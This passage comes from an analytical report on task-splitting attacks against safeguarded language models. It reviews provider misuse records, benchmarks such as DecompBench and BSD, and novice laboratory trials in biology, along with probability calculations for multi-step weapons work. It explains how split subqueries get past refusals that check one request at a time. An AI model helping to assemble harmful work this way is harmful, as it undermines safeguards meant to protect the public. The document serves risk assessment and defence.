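The most obvious gap in the record is attacks that no provider noticed. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The sample is large, but it includes only people who were caught. Successful splitting makes an attacker harder to catch, so the record probably understates how common it is. Suppose 1,000 attackers split their tasks and another 1,000 ask openly. If the provider catches 5% of the first group and 60% of the second, its records contain 50 attackers who split and 600 who didn't. Splitting then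 appears in about 8% of recorded cases, although half of all attackers used it.

The companies' choice of what to publish could bias the record in the other direction. Anthropic says that its 2026 report presents the most notable and novel activity it found, not typical misuse. An unusual method is more likely to appear in such a collection than a common one, so counting the published cases would not show how often attackers split tasks. These later cases also all come from one company, so they don't show how often it happens on other companies' models.

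A difference between two companies' reports could also reflect how they search for misuse rather than how their users behave. OpenAI says in its October 2025 threat report that it focuses on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions". A company that does this is more likely to find split tasks than one that reviews single flagged requests.

When a company finds a case of misuse, it often sees only the part that took place on its own models. Outsiders can sometimes fill in the rest. For instance, Microsoft published its own account of a method used in one of the 2026 espionage cases, although Anthropic does not describe the attackers in that case as splitting requests to hide their purpose.

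The security expert Bruce Schneier predicted in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* (Schneier, 2025) that attackers would be running their own models within a year, out of the companies' sight. That has happened only in part. The 2026 report describes a surveillance platform in Mali that runs entirely on local models, and a Chinese developer of military targeting software who used a self-hosted model alongside Claude. But it also describes criminals stealing access to commercial models, which suggests that many attackers still preferred them. Claude had helped to design the Malian platform, but because the finished system ran on local models, it could keep working after Anthropic banned the account.

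## How far the tested tasks resemble weapons work

No company appears to have published a case of deliberate splitting in biological or chemical work, so the evidence about those weapons comes almost entirely from experiments. How much we can infer from them depends on how closely the tested tasks resemble the real work. The table compares three of the main tests with an attempt to make a physical weapon.

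| Feature | Multiple-choice biology questions | Written chemistry procedures | DecompBench agent tasks | A real weapons effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent steps | One answer, from at most 12 subqueries | One written procedure per task | 3 to 9 subtasks | Many, over weeks or months |
| Telling a right answer from a wrong one | No feedback during the attack | Nobody carries out the procedure | The system records the result, but the attack doesn't adapt to it | Often possible only by trying, and sometimes much later |
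| Hands-on skill and materials | None | None | None, but the agent already has access to the company's systems | Both essential |
| Who knows enough to split the task | A small model that sees the answer options | Nobody has to; the attacker only picks a field | GPT-4o, with details of the company's systems | The attacker, who must know or discover the plan |
| What the attacker gets without the safeguarded model | About 30% right with a small open-weight model, up to 73% with a large one | The open-weight model's own attempt | 32% or 53% of split tasks with an open-weight agent | Publications, colleagues and open-weight models |
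| Active safeguards | The models' refusals | Refusals, and filters in one experiment | Refusals, one subtask at a time | Refusals, filters, account monitoring and controls on materials |

A real cyberattack needs no laboratory, and software usually reports a failure at once. DecompBench, which checks the state of a computer system, therefore resembles real cyber work more closely than the other two tests resemble real weapons work.

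Recognising a wrong answer may be harder than the tests suggest. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, a report on the model's abilities and safety, Anthropic says the model gave chemistry testers figures with the same confidence whether it had found them in a source, estimated them or made them up. The testers could tell which only by recalculating the figures, and an attacker who can do that already has much of the necessary expertise. Testers of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, told Anthropic that it helped most where they knew least, though one cautioned that this might partly be because people miss errors outside their own field. The problem is probably worse in a decomposition attack, because the weaker model usually combines the answers.

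### A laboratory trial with novices

The largest trial of whether language models help people with laboratory work took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without language models. The other 77 could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

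The participants worked alone on five tasks over 39 four-hour sessions. The tasks used a harmless virus and were modelled on producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked.

The main measure was the share of participants who completed a core sequence of three tasks. Of the 77 participants with model help, 4 (5.2%) did so, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) who had only the internet. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it to more than two and a half times what it would otherwise be. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. With so few successes,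 the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success.

The team later pooled the results of all five tasks, in an analysis it had not planned in advance. It estimated that model help makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So if 20% of people could complete a task with the internet alone, about 28% could do it with the internet and a model. The interval includes no effect and a small reduction in success, but the estimated probability that model help increases success is 85.5%.

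Other results also point to a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. The model group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps across the four main tasks. The models seem to have helped people more with starting the tasks than with finishing them.

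If three independent tasks each became 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the whole sequence would become $1.42^3 \approx 2.9$ times as likely to succeed. But the same analysis estimated only a 1.32-fold gain for the core sequence, perhaps partly because the models helped less on the tasks participants found hardest. Molecular cloning required precise choices of DNA fragments, and the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. A smaller share of the model group than of the internet group finished that task.

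### Written answers and laboratory results

The models in this trial had scored highly on written tests. One of the trial's organisers points out, in reflections published by the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Participants could use o3 throughout the trial.

People also gain much more from models when the task is on paper or on a computer than when it is in a laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology tasks, none of which involved a laboratory. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The lower end of that interval is just above the upper end of the interval for laboratory work.

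The two ratios aren't strictly comparable, because one measures the accuracy of answers and the other the completion of tasks. The study by Zhang and colleagues was also smaller. Ten people did all the written and multiple-choice tasks, and another 47 did the longer computing tasks, typically one each. Novices with models beat experts on three of the four sets that allowed a comparison, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Even so, participants in the two studies used several of the same models, and the contrast is large enough to suggest that much of the gain on written answers doesn't carry over to laboratory work.

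That matters because the decomposition experiments in biology and the training experiments in chemistry all end with a written answer, which someone would still have to put into practice.

The laboratory trial did not test splitting, though. The tasks were harmless and the developers' safety classifiers were off, so participants could ask directly for what they wanted. An attacker who had to split the questions would have had more work and probably no better answers. Hong and colleagues also removed several difficulties that a real attacker would face by supplying the laboratory and materials, simplifying some tasks, and not requiring participants to join the tasks into one continuous process.

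Hong and colleagues warn against treating their trial's result as an estimate of the worst case. The participants were ordinary volunteers with four hours of training in using models, and 40% of those given models never uploaded an image to one. A determined person might have used the models better, although heavier use did not predict success in cell culture within the trial. The models also date from mid-2025.

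In the study of written tasks, participants used models with their safeguards in place, and 89.6% reported little difficulty getting information that could also serve harmful purposes. Brown and colleagues had likewise found that two Claude models answered nearly all the questions in a widely used test of dangerous knowledge. An attacker apparently doesn't need to split requests to get much of the biology in such tests.

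### What held the novices back

How far the trial's result applies to newer models depends on why people failed. Improving the written advice might change little if they lacked hands-on skill, but a more accurate model could help a lot if the advice was wrong.

There is evidence for both explanations. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which fits the idea that some techniques are easier to learn by watching. But in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans report from the participants' transcripts that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. They conclude that a lack of hands-on skill was not the only barrier, and find that models from 2026 give more accurate advice.

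Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that inexperience in the laboratory is a weak safeguard. The cell culture results give this some support. Hong and colleagues had expected the task to be hard for people who had never learned it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. But very few people completed the whole core sequence, so success at one basic skill is not a good guide to the rest.

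Before the results were known, experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the core sequence. They overestimated both rates and the difference between them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters also considered a future trial in which models made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, so they expected a smaller relative increase in real harm than in laboratory success. This estimate is a judgement, and the same kind of forecast had just been wrong about the completed trial.

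### Trials with models from 2026

Most published trials of 2026 models with human participants have ended with a written plan. To test Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, Anthropic gave biologists with PhD-level training 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult but published virology procedure. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail.

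The 12 participants who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and the ten who used the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best attempts with either model still had two critical failures. An earlier group with the even older Opus 4.5 had averaged 5.6, better than the Opus 4.6 group, but those participants could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three. Small groups and changed conditions can greatly affect these averages. Anthropic also stresses that a large gap would remain between having a perfect protocol and carrying it out.

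In June, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 by having five teams of three people plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Every plan had critical gaps, though the teams reported moderate to high uplift on most parts of the work. They reported the least uplift on acquisition and production, which depend most on materials and practical skill.

A defensive exercise with the same model gave the most striking result. Six biologists, each paired with someone skilled in using language models, designed ways to protect a crop against a disease. Two of the three teams with a general biologist beat all three teams with a plant-disease specialist. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But if the ranking had been pure luck, the top two places would both have gone to generalists with probability

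$$\frac{3}{6} \times \frac{2}{5} = \frac{1}{5}.$$

Expert graders estimated that the designs would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, compared with the 16 hours the teams needed. No team worked without the model, so this estimate is untested.

The protocol trial used a version of the model without its safeguards, and the exercises with Mythos 5 generally did too. The results therefore give a rough upper bound on what users of similar skill could extract from these models by splitting up a task, but they don't measure how much would get past the safeguards. If PhD-level biologists can't write a working protocol with full access to a model, a weaker model is unlikely to assemble one from the stronger model's answers to harmless subqueries.

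### Ten steps in a row

A simple calculation shows how much depends on repeated attempts and on recognising success. Suppose a job has ten steps, all of them necessary, and the attacker has a 50.6% chance of getting each one right. This is the share of BSD's 50 biology questions that the best decomposition attack on GPT-5 answered correctly. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten right is

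$$0.506^{10} \approx 0.1\%.$$

Now suppose the attacker can try each step three times and always knows when an attempt has worked. The chance of at least one success per step is $1 - 0.494^3 \approx 87.9\%$, so the chance for the whole job becomes

$$0.879^{10} \approx 28\%.$$

The same calculation gives very different results for other scores from the BSD experiments.

| Chance per step | Where the figure comes from | One try per step | Three tries, success always recognised |
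|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Small open-weight model alone, splitting the question | 0.0006% | 1.5% |
| 34% | Best decomposition attack on GPT-5, after removing lucky guesses | 0.002% | 3.5% |
| 50.6% | The same attack, as scored | 0.1% | 28% |
| 73% | Large open-weight model alone | 4% | 82% |

These percentages are not estimates of anyone's chance of making a weapon. Answering a multiple-choice biology question is different from carrying out a step in a procedure, and no real procedure consists of ten equal steps. Removing lucky guesses alone lowers the 28% figure to 3.5%.

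The assumption that the attacker always recognises success is probably the least realistic, and it makes the result too high. Some mistakes show up only at the end. If an attacker has three candidate answers for each of ten steps and can't check them separately, there are $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ possible combinations. Repeated tries also tend to fail together, because a model that lacks a fact is likely to give the same wrong answer again. If it always does, three tries are no better than one, and the chance of success falls back to 0.1%.

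Differences in difficulty between steps also lower the overall success rate. If one step has a 1% chance of success per try, an attacker with three tries at it will complete the whole job at most about 3% of the time, even if every other step always succeeds.

The assumptions can also fail in ways that help the attacker. People who are good at one step are often good at the next, so successes tend to be concentrated in the same people. If half of all attackers get each step right 90% of the time and the other half 11.2% of the time, the average is still 50.6%, but with a single try per step, about 17% of attackers would complete the job instead of 0.1%. Attackers may also have more than three tries. With ten, under the same favourable assumptions, the chance of success is about 99%. Extra tries take almost no effort when the task is to get a program to run, but in a laboratory they use up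 time and materials and may attract attention.

The trial by Hong and colleagues gave its participants fairly favourable conditions. They had unlimited attempts over eight weeks, could get test results for the cloning task within 24 hours, and had to complete only three core tasks. Still, only 9 of the 153 completed all three, so repeated tries and good feedback evidently weren't enough for most novices.

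Small improvements also matter more when every step in a chain must succeed. Participants with Opus 4.6 avoided about 63% of the 18 critical failures on average, and those with Mythos Preview about 76%. If the failures were independent, the chance of avoiding all 18 would be about 0.03% with the older model and 0.7% with the newer one, more than 20 times as high. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if the average had fallen below 1.8 failures, which under the same assumption gives a chance of at least 15%. In this calculation, a modest further improvement in the average could therefore raise the chance of avoiding all 18 much more than the last one did.

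### The weak model doesn't stay weak

The highest result in the table of chains came from Qwen3 235B working alone, with no attack on a safeguarded model. Brown and colleagues used the small Qwen2.5 7B as the baseline for their main results, but it was already an old model when GPT-5 came out. The safeguarded model's measured contribution therefore includes all the progress that open-weight developers made between the two releases.

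How much a safeguarded model adds to what an attacker can do therefore depends on how far open-weight models lag behind it. If the lag is four months, an attacker who splits a task today gets help that an unrestricted model will give directly in about four months. Getting that help early could decide whether a break-in planned for next week succeeds, but an attacker whose weapons effort takes a year could do most of the work after open-weight models had caught up. In that case, the safeguards would delay the help more than they prevented it.

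A single figure can't fully describe how far open-weight models lag. They could be further behind in dangerous biology than in programming if their developers remove sensitive material from the training data. The largest ones also need expensive hardware, so some attackers will be limited to smaller models. When progress is fast, a lag of four months can mean a large difference in ability.

Uplift can also shrink without the danger shrinking. When the attacker uses Qwen3 235B, adding GPT-5 gives no uplift, yet the attacker answers far more questions than the small model did with GPT-5's help. Uplift measures what the safeguards on one model can still prevent and leaves out the harm an attacker can do without that model.

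### Too high or too low

The experiments may overstate the danger, because the attacker is spared much of the planning, no provider compares the requests with each other, and nobody has to make anything physical. The trials with people support this view for physical weapons. Even without safeguards, models gave novices at most modest help in the laboratory, and experts' plans still contained mistakes that would have made the plans fail.

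The experiments may instead understate what a capable attacker could do, because the attacks are so simple. Kothamasu and colleagues sent their subtasks in a fixed order and never corrected an error. The biology attacks used a small model to split up the task, and training that model a little further improved the results against most targets. A person who works on one goal for months can rephrase a refused question, check an answer against a textbook and give up on an approach that isn't working.

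These readings can both be true, because the first is mostly about how much a successful answer helps an attacker and the second is about how often an attacker can get one. The first seems more important for a novice who wants a physical weapon, since most of the practical work would remain even with better answers. In cyber operations, where attackers can test each step with little effort and need no materials, tests that use simple attacks may well underestimate the risk.

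Trained groups are the hardest case to judge. They can recognise wrong answers, they know which parts to ask for, and they may already have a laboratory. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 helped more with chemistry when the user had more expertise. The weapons developers in Anthropic's misuse reports had the skills and hardware they needed before they turned to Claude. The laboratory trial excluded people with such experience, so its modest result is little guide to how much a model would help trained groups.
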